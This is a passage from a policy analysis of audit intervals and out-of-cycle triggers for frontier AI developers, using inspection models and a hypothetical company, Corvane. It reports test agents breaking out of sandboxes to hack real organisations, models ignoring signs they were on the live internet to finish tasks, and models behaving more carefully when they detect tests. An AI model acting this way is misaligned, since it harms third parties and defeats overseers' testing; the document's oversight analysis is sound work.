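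This is close to how Devkaran and O'Farrell got their data, which came from records from every month rather than from the surveyors' visit. It works only if Corvane has to keep complete logs and can't edit them. It also can't detect conduct that leaves no record, such as a manager discouraging an engineer from raising a problem.

### How far this carries over to AI developers

Extra effort around a known date is the most likely of these effects to appear at an AI company, because it depends on people rather than on what they make. Engineers can finish overdue training, complete missing forms and hold a postponed threat review in the weeks before an auditor arrives, much as hospital staff did. The effect is probably weaker for technical safeguards that run all year without anyone's attention.

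Evaluators who stay for months, as METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are meant to, might keep staff more careful for longer. Staff might also get used to them and stop taking extra care. The hospital surveyors stayed for a week, so Barnett's figures can't show whether staff would still have been more careful in the fourth month of a longer visit.

These studies would be hard to repeat in AI because there are so few companies. Barnett and colleagues studied nearly 2,000 hospitals, while Illinois will cover a handful of developers. Suppose those developers have ten serious incidents a year between them, and audits prevent the same share as inspections did in California. The total would fall by about one, but chance alone could easily move it by three in either direction. Incident counts would take many years to show whether audits were working, and by then the companies and their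 models would be very different.

Having few companies does make targeting easier in one way. A regulator with 960 factories has to decide which ones to skip, but one with six developers can examine them all and spend the most time on the models and safeguards that need it. The regulator could still have poor information, as Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, because each developer knows its own weak points far better.

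AI products also change much faster. Devkaran and O'Farrell could treat a fall in compliance as a fall in effort because their hospital kept the same leaders, structure and services for four years. At Corvane, safety could get worse without anyone becoming careless. Its filter might work in 2028 as it did in 2027, while a new model gives dangerous answers to questions worded in ways the filter wasn't built to catch.

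Findings therefore probably go out of date faster at an AI developer than at a school, where the building, most of the subjects and some of the teachers stay the same for years. But it would be wrong to convert Ofsted's 13 years into a number of months, because the English figures come from very long gaps between inspections and can't show whether a finding about a frontier model is still reliable after three months or twelve.

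A frontier model may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, and act more carefully than it does with customers. Surprise audits don't prevent this, because giving the company's staff no warning doesn't make a test harder for the model to detect. Auditors can partly avoid the problem by sampling logs of real use, which record how the model behaved during ordinary work. But logs only show how it handled requests people have made, and the most dangerous requests may be ones nobody has tried yet.

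## How often should an AI developer be audited?

Auditing too rarely lets faults persist, while auditing too often uses up money and the time of people who could be fixing them. Engineers have long faced the same choice with machines, which Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe as balancing the cost of inspections against the cost of an undetected breakdown. The engineers' calculations can't settle how often to audit a company, because people, unlike machines, respond to inspection, but they are a good way to find out which facts about a developer matter most.

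### The basic trade-off

A lapse is any failure that an audit might find. For example, Corvane's biology filter might stop working on one product, or its engineers might stop following the escalation procedure. Suppose each audit costs *c*, lapses arise at a rate of *r* a year, and each lapse costs *d* a year until someone finds it.

If Corvane has an audit every *T* years, it spends *c/T* a year on audits. A lapse can begin at any point between two audits, so on average it lasts half the interval before the next one, a standard result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives for machines. Lapses therefore cost *r·d·T/2* a year, and the total is:

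*yearly cost = c/T + r·d·T/2*

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when:

*T = √(2c/(r·d))*

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an audit costs $2 million, including Corvane's staff time, and an undetected lapse costs $64 million a year. The $64 million could represent a small chance of a much larger loss, since a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $64 billion disaster also averages $64 million a year.

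| How often lapses arise | Best interval | Yearly cost of audits | Yearly cost of lapses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 16 years | 1 year | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Once in 4 years | 6 months | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Once a year | 3 months | $8 million | $8 million | $16 million |

Because of the square root, the best interval halves only when lapses become four times as common. Choosing a moderately wrong interval also adds little cost. If Corvane has a lapse once in 16 years, auditing it twice a year or once every two years brings the total to $5 million, compared with $4 million at the best interval. A large mistake is expensive, though. If Corvane has a lapse every year but is audited only once a year, the total is $34 million, compared with $16 million at the best interval.

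Nobody knows *d* for a frontier developer, even roughly. If the yearly chance of the $64 billion disaster were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the best interval in the first row would fall from a year to about five weeks. Someone who wants monthly audits and someone who wants yearly ones may disagree only about that chance. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a method for choosing the schedule with the least bad worst case when the probability of failure is unknown. This method is attractive for AI, but it still needs a figure for the damage.

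The formula also assumes that *r·T* is small, so that a second lapse rarely starts before an audit has found the first. But even with a lapse every year and quarterly audits, it overstates the cost of lapses by less than a tenth if a safeguard that is already broken can't break again.

The formula's assumption that only the outside auditor finds lapses matters more. If Corvane's internal auditor quickly caught three-quarters of them, the outside auditor would face a quarter as many, and the best interval would double. The formula also leaves out deterrence, so it undervalues frequent audits if the prospect of an audit makes lapses rarer.

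Finally, it assumes that Corvane fixes a lapse on the day of the audit. If Corvane learns about the lapse only from a report three months later, the delay costs another $16 million per lapse, however often the auditor comes. An auditor can avoid most of that cost by telling the company right away and writing the report afterwards.

### Thorough or frequent?

Real auditors miss things. If an audit finds a given lapse with probability *p*, the average delay before someone finds it is:

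*T/2 + T(1 − p)/p*

Suppose audits are held at intervals of *T*, and each has a probability *p* of finding a given lapse. The first audit comes *T/2* after the lapse begins, on average. An average of *(1 − p)/p* audits miss the lapse before one finds it, and each miss adds *T* to the delay. If the auditor has an even chance of finding the lapse, the average delay is *1.5T*, three times as long as with a perfect auditor.

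| Chance that an audit finds the lapse | Average delay, yearly audits | Average delay, six-monthly audits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 9 months |
| 80% | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 90% | 7.3 months | 3.7 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 3 months |

A yearly audit that finds 80% of lapses is as good as six-monthly audits that each find half. So if the budget for Corvane's auditor doubles, adding a second visit is better only if a single visit using the whole budget would find fewer than 80% of lapses.

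These figures probably overstate the benefit of frequent audits, because the formula assumes that each audit's chance of finding a problem is independent of earlier audits. An auditor who missed a problem last year because it wasn't on the checklist will miss it again this year. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for tests that can miss a failure, but using them would require knowing how often auditors miss problems, which nobody has measured for frontier developers.

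Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the company. The auditor may examine the best-known product while staff use a riskier model internally, or test a model with different settings from the ones customers get. Parts that are each safe may be dangerous in combination. A company may also protect its public product well but guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any filter. Repeating an audit with the same scope would not catch these problems, though a wider audit might.

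### Fixed dates or surprise visits?

So far we have assumed that lapses are accidents that happen at the same rate whatever the audit schedule. But companies decide how much effort to put into safety, and the timing of audits affects that decision.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm that profits from a good reputation and a regulator that can pay to inspect it and publish the result. Effort makes the firm more likely to have high quality at the next inspection, but quality changes over time, so effort long before an inspection earns the firm little. If inspection dates are fixed, the firm's motivation is weakest just after an inspection and stronger than necessary just before the next one. If the inspector is equally likely to come on any day, motivation stays constant.

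Let *i* be the interest rate, *λ* the speed at which quality changes, and *k* the cost of effort as a share of what a perfect reputation earns. Then define *q = k(i + λ)/λ*. The longest fixed interval that keeps the firm making a full effort throughout is:

*ln(1/q)/(i + λ)*

The lowest rate of random inspections that does the same is:

*(i + λ)q/(1 − q)*

One example from Varas and colleagues uses *i* = 0.1, *λ* = 1 and *k* = 0.2. If the unit of time is a year, fixed inspections must happen at least once every 17 months, while random ones can average one every 39 months. With random inspections, the regulator gets the same minimum effort from fewer than half as many inspections.

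Fixed dates are better if the regulator mainly wants information to base decisions on, because a random inspection may come a week after the last one, when there is little new to learn. If effort and information both matter, the best policy in the model combines fixed and random timing. After an inspection, each firm has a period without inspections. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool, from which it picks firms to inspect at random.

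In the model, random inspections become more attractive when inspections are expensive, when effort is costly to the firm, and when quality changes so fast that a firm can tidy up just before a known date. All three probably apply to frontier developers. But the model also assumes that an inspection fully reveals quality and hardly burdens the firm, and neither is true of an AI audit. It also leaves out fines, and Varas and colleagues expect that limited fines would make fixed dates more attractive.

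Random audits are also harder to verify when there are only a few developers. A regulator with thousands of restaurants can prove that it inspects a set share of them at random each year. But if a regulator of six AI developers hasn't visited one of them for two years, outsiders can't tell whether that was chance, neglect or favouritism. Choosing developers by public draw would help show that the selection was random.

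In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) reach a different result for firms that are supposed to report their own lapses. In their model, the regulator gets the most compliance from predictable, periodic inspections, which it suspends while a firm is reporting that it doesn't comply. AI developers may be closer to this case, since several laws require them to report serious incidents. But self-reporting helps only with lapses the developer has noticed.

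Surprise visits are worth the disruption mainly for checking conduct that leaves no record. When conduct is logged, an auditor can announce the visit and still sample past logs at random.

### Certificates that expire too soon

Companies sometimes seek a certificate because customers expect one, and this can lead to too much checking. *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) studies firms that can pay to prove their quality whenever they like. Customers learn from a missing certificate as well as from a new one. Once they expect a good firm to renew every six months, a firm that waits a year looks bad, so it has to renew that often too.

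Marinovic and colleagues call this an over-certification trap. In the worst cases, good firms spend everything they gain from their reputation on certification, which leaves them less reason to invest in quality. Making certificates cheaper doesn't solve this, because firms respond by renewing them more often.

The remedy in the model is an industry standard that sets how long a certificate lasts. If the term is too short, firms waste money and lose some of their incentive to improve. If it is too long, a firm that has just passed can reduce its effort, because much of the effect of work done now will have faded before the next test.

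US doctors had a similar dispute over how often specialists should renew their certificates. In 1990, the American Board of Medical Specialties, which oversees these voluntary certificates, introduced renewal every ten years. In 2014 it moved to every two to five years, with extra requirements in between. More than 20,000 doctors signed a petition to go back to ten. They had an obvious interest in less testing, so their protest is evidence that the new rules were a burden, but it doesn't show whether the extra tests improved care.

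AI developers are far from having too many overlapping audits. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described a few weeks' work on a single system as the peak of current practice. But audits could start to overlap if every large customer, insurer and government demanded its own certificate on its own date. Agreeing on one validity period would prevent much of that.

The model also covers only the quality that customers lose when a firm reduces its effort. A frontier developer's failure could harm people who aren't its customers, and neither the company nor its customers have enough reason to pay to prevent that. A term that suits the industry may therefore be too long to protect everyone else.

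### How much changes in a year?

One way to measure how fast AI models are changing is to track their task horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both put the horizon's doubling time at about four months. At that pace, the horizon grows by a factor of *2^(m/4)* in *m* months.

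| Age of the evidence | Growth in task horizon since then |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times |
| 27 months | 108 times |
| 36 months | 512 times |

If the best model could do an hour's work when the auditor tested it, the best model a year later could do a full working day's work. After three years, the usual life of a management-system certificate, the best model could do about thirteen weeks' work. The 27-month row corresponds to the age that Corvane's oldest evidence reaches under yearly audits.

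These growth factors depend heavily on the doubling time. If it were seven months, growth would be about 3-fold over one year and 35-fold over three. The three-year figures assume that each trend continues and are not forecasts.

Task length also doesn't measure risk. A model that can work alone for a week is more useful to a hacker than one that can work for an hour, but it isn't obviously forty times as dangerous, and the company may have improved its safeguards in the meantime. The horizon does show that a test of what models can do goes out of date much faster than a finding about, say, who may approve a release, but it can't show whether Corvane's biology filter works.

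The interval formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the damage from a lapse, *d*, doubled every four months along with the task horizon, and nothing else changed, a best interval of twelve months would shrink to about four months after one year and six weeks after two. If the damage doubled only once a year, it would shrink to eight and a half months after one year and six months after two. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, but unless safeguards improve just as fast, an interval that is right today will be too long later. A law that requires yearly audits with no way to shorten the interval therefore needs a review date.

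### Four levels of assurance

An audit interval is hard to judge without knowing how thorough each audit is. Brundage and colleagues describe what each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would involve and give cost figures, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system and some internal information about it | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
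| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | One or more systems, internal records, staff interviews, some monitoring | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and all company activities | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, with technical proof that the records are genuine | Methods of cheating that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

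At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring, so the auditor would notice a large training run the company hadn't disclosed.

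At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be actively trying to deceive them. The audit involves several independent teams, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year with some investment. They guessed that AAL-3 would be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they marked both dates as uncertain.

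Corvane could spend $2 million a year on either four AAL-1 audits at $500,000 each or two AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. If an AAL-1 audit has a 30% chance of finding a particular lapse and an AAL-2 audit has a 70% chance, the average delay before the lapse is found is 8.5 months with AAL-1 and 5.6 months with AAL-2. These percentages are invented, and the better choice depends on the kind of lapse. An AAL-1 audit has almost no chance of finding that engineers ignore a written procedure, because the auditor sees only the procedure. But it may be nearly as good as an AAL-2 audit at finding a dangerous ability that ordinary tests would reveal in a new model, and it would happen twice as often.

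The higher levels also limit how short the interval between audits can be. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so with quarterly audits the next one could begin before the last had finished. At AAL-3 the audit is essentially continuous, and the interval is how often the auditor publishes conclusions.

### Different speeds for different parts

Most proposals set a single interval for the whole company. Illinois will require a yearly audit, and the federal FRONTIER Act would require a report on the largest developers every six months. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill's distinction between compliance audits and adequacy assessments. He argues that only the largest developers should face an adequacy assessment, because it takes much more work than a compliance audit.

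The bill would therefore apply the more expensive review more often. Under the formula, if an adequacy assessment costs four times as much as a compliance audit, halving the interval makes sense only if the expected yearly damage from lapses, *r·d*, is sixteen times as high. That is possible for the largest developers, because their models are probably the most capable and have the most users. But the six-month interval is clearly a judgement rather than a calculated figure.

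Brundage and colleagues would set the audit interval for each part of the company by how fast it changes. They suggest deep reviews of governance, safety culture and security every six or twelve months. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger separate reviews. For the settings and behaviour of models in use, they want continuous automated monitoring that raises an alert when either moves outside the limits the auditor approved.

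The same formula can produce all these speeds if each part has its own numbers. The figures for Corvane here are again invented.

| What the auditor checks | Cost per check | Lapses | Cost of a lapse until found | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves releases and how staff raise problems | $1 million | 1 in 8 years | $16 million a year | 12 months |
| Security of the model's weights | $250,000 | 1 in 2 years | $16 million a year | 3 months |
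| Settings of the biology filter, by software | $1,000 | 4 a year | $10 million a year | 2 to 3 days |

Security audits are more frequent here than Brundage and colleagues suggest. A good argument for this is that a company can't recover a stolen model, though it can repair a bad procedure. Governance can also change quickly, as when Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in under six months.

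Continuous auditing works well only for a narrow range of checks. Software can confirm every hour that a filter is running and that the model in use is the one the auditor tested, but it can't assess whether Corvane is worried about the right threats or detect that engineers are afraid to raise problems. Brundage and colleagues point out that some serious events are small and hard to spot, such as someone leaving a data centre with a model on a USB stick.

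Constant checks also produce false alarms. A monitor that runs every hour and is wrong 1% of the time would raise about 88 false alarms a year, and staff who deal with one every four days may start to dismiss them.

### Are there enough auditors?

More frequent audits require more auditors. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two years of work for one person. If a full audit took the same effort, auditing six developers would require 12 full-time specialists for yearly audits, 24 for six-monthly audits and 48 for quarterly audits. Even 48 is a small number for an industry of this size, but they would have to include experts in biology, computer security and AI who have no stake in the companies they audit.

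Independent auditors will probably be harder to find than skilled ones. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies, and that excluding them all might leave too few auditors. They would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company under audit but let other team members own them if they disclose it. This seems a reasonable compromise while the profession is small, although a specialist with valuable shares could still shape a finding that the lead auditor isn't expert enough to question.

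King is more optimistic about the supply of assessors. He expects the federal bill to attract former engineers from AI companies, people from insurance and staff from government AI institutes. He also thinks competition will improve their work, because no developer will want an assessor known for being slow or incompetent. Competition is likely to make assessors quick, but a developer choosing between two quick assessors has no obvious reason to prefer the stricter one. King's other safeguard, that the government can take away the licence of an assessor who does poor work, is more convincing.

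If a law demands more audits than qualified people can carry out, auditors will do less thorough work. Brundage and colleagues want regular public reports on how much auditing capacity exists, so that legislators can set requirements to match. They also suggest training academic researchers as auditors, as many already have the technical skills. Until there are enough qualified auditors, one audit a year by a strong team seems better than four by whoever is available.

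### Burden and box-ticking

Cost is a weak objection to frequent audits. A $2 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois will cover 0.4% of its revenue, and quarterly audits would cost 1.6%. The burden on a few key employees is a more serious objection, because the people who can explain a safeguard to an auditor are usually the ones who maintain it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for doubling the interval between its model tests in 2024.

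Frequent audits can also make the tests less reliable. Each time an auditor tests a developer's systems with a set of questions, the developer has another chance to see them, and they may end up in the next model's training data. That model would then do well on the test without being any safer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding marked items to the questions to detect whether a model has trained on them.

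The most common worry is that repeated audits become box-ticking. Companies learn what the auditor measures and improve that, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues add that standards usually take years to update while AI models change within months, so auditors may be checking against outdated standards. The factory experiment in Gujarat, where twice as many inspections barely improved compliance, suggests that the worry is justified when the extra inspections are poorly targeted.

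Automated evidence partly addresses this. If Corvane's systems record every change to the filter in a log that staff can't edit, the auditor can read the log without interviewing anyone, and several audits can use the same log. That lowers *c*, which makes a shorter interval worthwhile, and leaves auditors more time for questions that need judgement. However, they may concentrate on whatever the logs record.

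Another reply is to audit different areas at different times. Instead of one large audit each January, Corvane's auditor could look at governance in January, security in April, biological safeguards in July and internal use of models in October. This spreads the work and brings the auditor back every three months, but each area still gets only one check a year, so a lapse there still lasts six months on average.

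The auditor could also pick one of the four areas at random each quarter, so that Corvane couldn't predict which would be next. The earlier formula for missed lapses covers this case, with *T* equal to three months and *p* to 25%, and the average delay rises to 10.5 months. There is also a 10% chance that the auditor won't check a particular area in the next two years. Random choice keeps staff careful but slows detection, which is the same conflict between effort and information that Varas and colleagues found. A fixed yearly turn for each area, plus one small extra check chosen at random each quarter, would keep most of the benefits of fixed and random schedules.

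A company like Corvane could sensibly start with a full audit every year, a shorter visit after six months to examine whatever has changed or failed, and automated checks in between. The auditor should then adjust the interval based on the findings. Varas and colleagues note that where inspections are a burden, a regulator can reward good performance with fewer of them.

A clean record should lengthen the interval between audits only slightly at first. Suppose Corvane's auditor starts by guessing that the company has one lapse every four years, and gives that guess as much weight as four years of experience. At that rate, the best interval for a $2 million audit is six months. If two years of audits that catch every lapse find none, the estimate falls to one lapse every six years and the interval grows to only about seven months. If they find two lapses, the estimate rises to one every two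 years and the interval shrinks to about four months. If the auditor misses half of all lapses, two clean years are even weaker evidence, and there is almost no reason to lengthen the interval.

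## When should an incident or a new model bring an audit forward?

A yearly audit with a shorter visit after six months suits a company whose lapses occur at a steady rate. But a break-in or a much more capable model can invalidate an auditor's findings the day after the visit. An out-of-cycle audit is triggered by such an event rather than scheduled in advance. A rule for these audits must specify which events count, who declares that one has happened, how fast the auditor must act and whether the next scheduled audit keeps its date.

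### Two routes in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create two kinds of out-of-cycle review for the largest developers. In the first, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an ad hoc assessment at any time, regardless of the schedule the assessor (the IVO) has chosen. The assessment could check an earlier finding or whether the developer made the repairs it promised, or it could follow up on a significant change in risk, for example after a "critical safety incident" or a "substantial modification". The bill sets no deadline for finishing an ad hoc assessment, so the Under Secretary would have to set one.

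A critical safety incident can be the theft of a model's weights, an actual catastrophe, or a "loss of control" of a model, a term the bill doesn't define. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A substantial modification is a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that "necessitates" a risk assessment. This definition is nearly circular, because the term is meant to help people decide when an assessment is necessary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria.

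The second route starts with the IVO. It must send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds because of new information, new abilities or material changes to a model. It must do the same if the repairs it recommended would no longer be enough, or if what the developer said about its response is no longer true. Suppose a developer received a favourable report on 1 March 2030, and the IVO concludes on 14 June that the finding no longer holds. The latest dates are:

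- 21 June (7 days): the IVO sends its supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously.
- 28 June (7 more days): the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do.
- 5 July (7 more days): the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
- 12 July (21 days after the developer received the report): the developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary.

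If the IVO thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can restrict the model by emergency order.

This is fast, but the first seven days run from the IVO's conclusion, not from the event. The developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary once it has good reason to believe one occurred, but the bill doesn't require it to tell the IVO. An IVO that hears about the incident late, or takes two months to reach a conclusion, may not have missed any deadline. But it has a good reason to report early, because it can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the problem and the developer failed to carry out the repairs it recommended.

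The bill requires the developer to publish the IVO's regular reports but not its supplemental ones. In this example, customers could read the favourable March report on the developer's website all summer while officials held a newer one contradicting it. Some secrecy is sensible if the new report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but a short public notice that the March finding no longer holds would help attackers very little.

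### Triggers in Europe and in company policies

Under the EU code of practice, the developer decides when a trigger has occurred. A signatory must update its safety report on a model when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, and serious incidents or near misses involving that model or a similar one. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model. This is better than reviewing the change after millions of people have started using the model.

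Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used growth in effective compute to trigger new tests. This measure leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "substantial modification", as long as the developer measures growth from the last model it tested and not from the last update. If Corvane makes six updates that each add 30% to effective compute, each one falls far short of Anthropic's old fourfold trigger, but together they multiply effective compute by 4.8.

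Raw computing power may be becoming a worse guide to when an audit is due, though. After spending 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A trigger tied to raw compute would therefore have prompted audits at the old pace while the models improved almost twice as fast.

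A trigger can instead depend on what a model can do or has helped to do, but then someone has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. One of Anthropic's conditions for a compulsory outside review is that a model contributes to a rough doubling in the speed of AI progress. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so even a long outside study could not establish for certain whether progress on this measure had doubled.

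METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the company would soon report where it stood against its policy (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

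Readers can't easily judge whether a change warrants an early audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. McCandlish defends this by arguing that the details would show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but if readers can't see the evidence, it is a poor idea to let the company alone decide when to call an early audit. A simple alternative is to let either the company or its outside reviewer call one. A false alarm would lead to one unnecessary review, which is usually less harmful than missing a real change.

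### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real systems during tests.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI starts a series of hacking tests with agents that are supposed to be isolated from one another |
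| 11–13 July | About 700 of the agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models had broken out of the test |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its test records and stops all its cyber evaluations (tests of hacking ability) |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its evaluation partner and contacts the organisations affected |
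| 29 July | OpenAI and METR agree on an outside investigation, which starts that evening |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report on the OpenAI incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces that outside cyber evaluations have resumed |
| September | Anthropic reports a fourth incident and an agreement with METR to investigate all four |

METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the attack ended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice because the first sets of records were incomplete, bringing the total to six days. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment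 but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records, which is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a whole limited audit costs.

The investigation covered seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI, on topics such as what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, although agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or whether the planned repairs were adequate. Those are among the first things an out-of-cycle auditor should ask, so the investigation was useful for understanding the agents but could not show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it,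 nothing it removed was important to their conclusions.

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, OpenAI would presumably have had an IVO under contract already. The IVO would have had a legal right of access to relevant records and staff, and OpenAI could not have limited it to seven questions. The IVO might have lacked METR's skill at interpreting the behaviour of AI agents, but the bill lets an IVO hire specialists for part of an assessment. The existing IVO is in an awkward position after an incident, because it may have to explain why it didn't foresee the problem in its last report. The bill seems to let the Under Secretary choose a different IVO for an ad hoc assessment, and doing so would often be wise after a serious incident.

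### An incident can also stop the testing

Anthropic's incidents happened during outside evaluations, or at least in environments that an outside firm had built. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking so that the tests would show their full ability. They were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were not, and they got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding with the evaluation partner, Irregular. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests of an Anthropic model, which it had deliberately connected to the internet.

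Stopping the tests was clearly right while nobody knew whether the next one would harm another company, but outsiders lost a way to examine the models when they had most reason to. Reuters reported on 31 August that outside testing had resumed, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the pause in the company's own tests as brief. For part of the summer, then, Anthropic could apparently test unreleased models for hacking ability while outside evaluators could not.

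Anthropic now expects outside evaluators to seal off the test environment by default, check it before every evaluation, tell the model which targets are off limits, and monitor tests live so that they can stop one that goes wrong. It says it follows the same rules itself. These conditions are sensible, but they let the company being tested decide who is fit to test it, so in the long run it would be better for a regulator or standards body to set them.

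OpenAI's response to the breach had a similar side effect. It deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't run experiments on it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't access it either.

Auditors can avoid much of this problem by separating model tests from the rest of their work. During Anthropic's halt, an auditor could still have read test logs, interviewed staff and checked that the tests had stopped. Anthropic's September agreement with METR allows much of this work. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers records from outside the incident period, and permits employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of December 2026.

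Before METR's investigation began, collecting records for it in August helped Anthropic find the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic's July search had covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. After finding the incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar severity.

This investigation has much better access than METR had for one routine review of Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the risk report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. Still, companies seem more willing to open their records after a public failure than before one, which is a reason to agree on an auditor's emergency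 access in advance.

### Fast warnings and slower explanations

Early accounts of an incident are often wrong. In July, a week after it began searching its records, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It changed its view in September, and now thinks the models ignored evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to risk harm to complete their task. Wijk and colleagues also revised their report substantially after each return to OpenAI. They started with about 285 agent records, and OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196 for the third visit.

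Seven days is therefore long enough for an auditor to warn that an old finding no longer holds, but often too short to explain why. The FRONTIER Act requires the supplemental report to include any further corrective actions needed, which may push an IVO to recommend fixes before it understands the problem. A better rule might require a short warning within seven days and a full report within about 60 days, with interim restrictions if the danger justifies them. Sixty days would have been enough for METR's OpenAI investigation, which took 28 days from agreement to publication, but perhaps not for its larger one at Anthropic.

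### Does the next audit keep its date?

Suppose an incident on 1 September 2028 leads Corvane's auditor to examine the biology filter and report on 1 November. The next full report is due on 1 April 2029. If its due date is instead counted from the extra audit, it moves to 1 November 2029, and the oldest evidence on everything except the filter will be 34 months old when the report comes out, instead of 27. Corvane would get seven more months before its next full audit, even though the incident is a sign that lapses may be more common than the auditor thought.

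It is better to keep the April date and let the auditor reuse the November work on the filter. ABET's short return visits likewise leave the date of a department's next full review unchanged. The case for postponing the April audit is stronger if the extra audit covered the whole company, since a second full audit five months later would find little new and take up the same few employees' time. Even then, someone outside the company should approve the change, because Corvane could otherwise invite a quick early audit to put off a tougher one.

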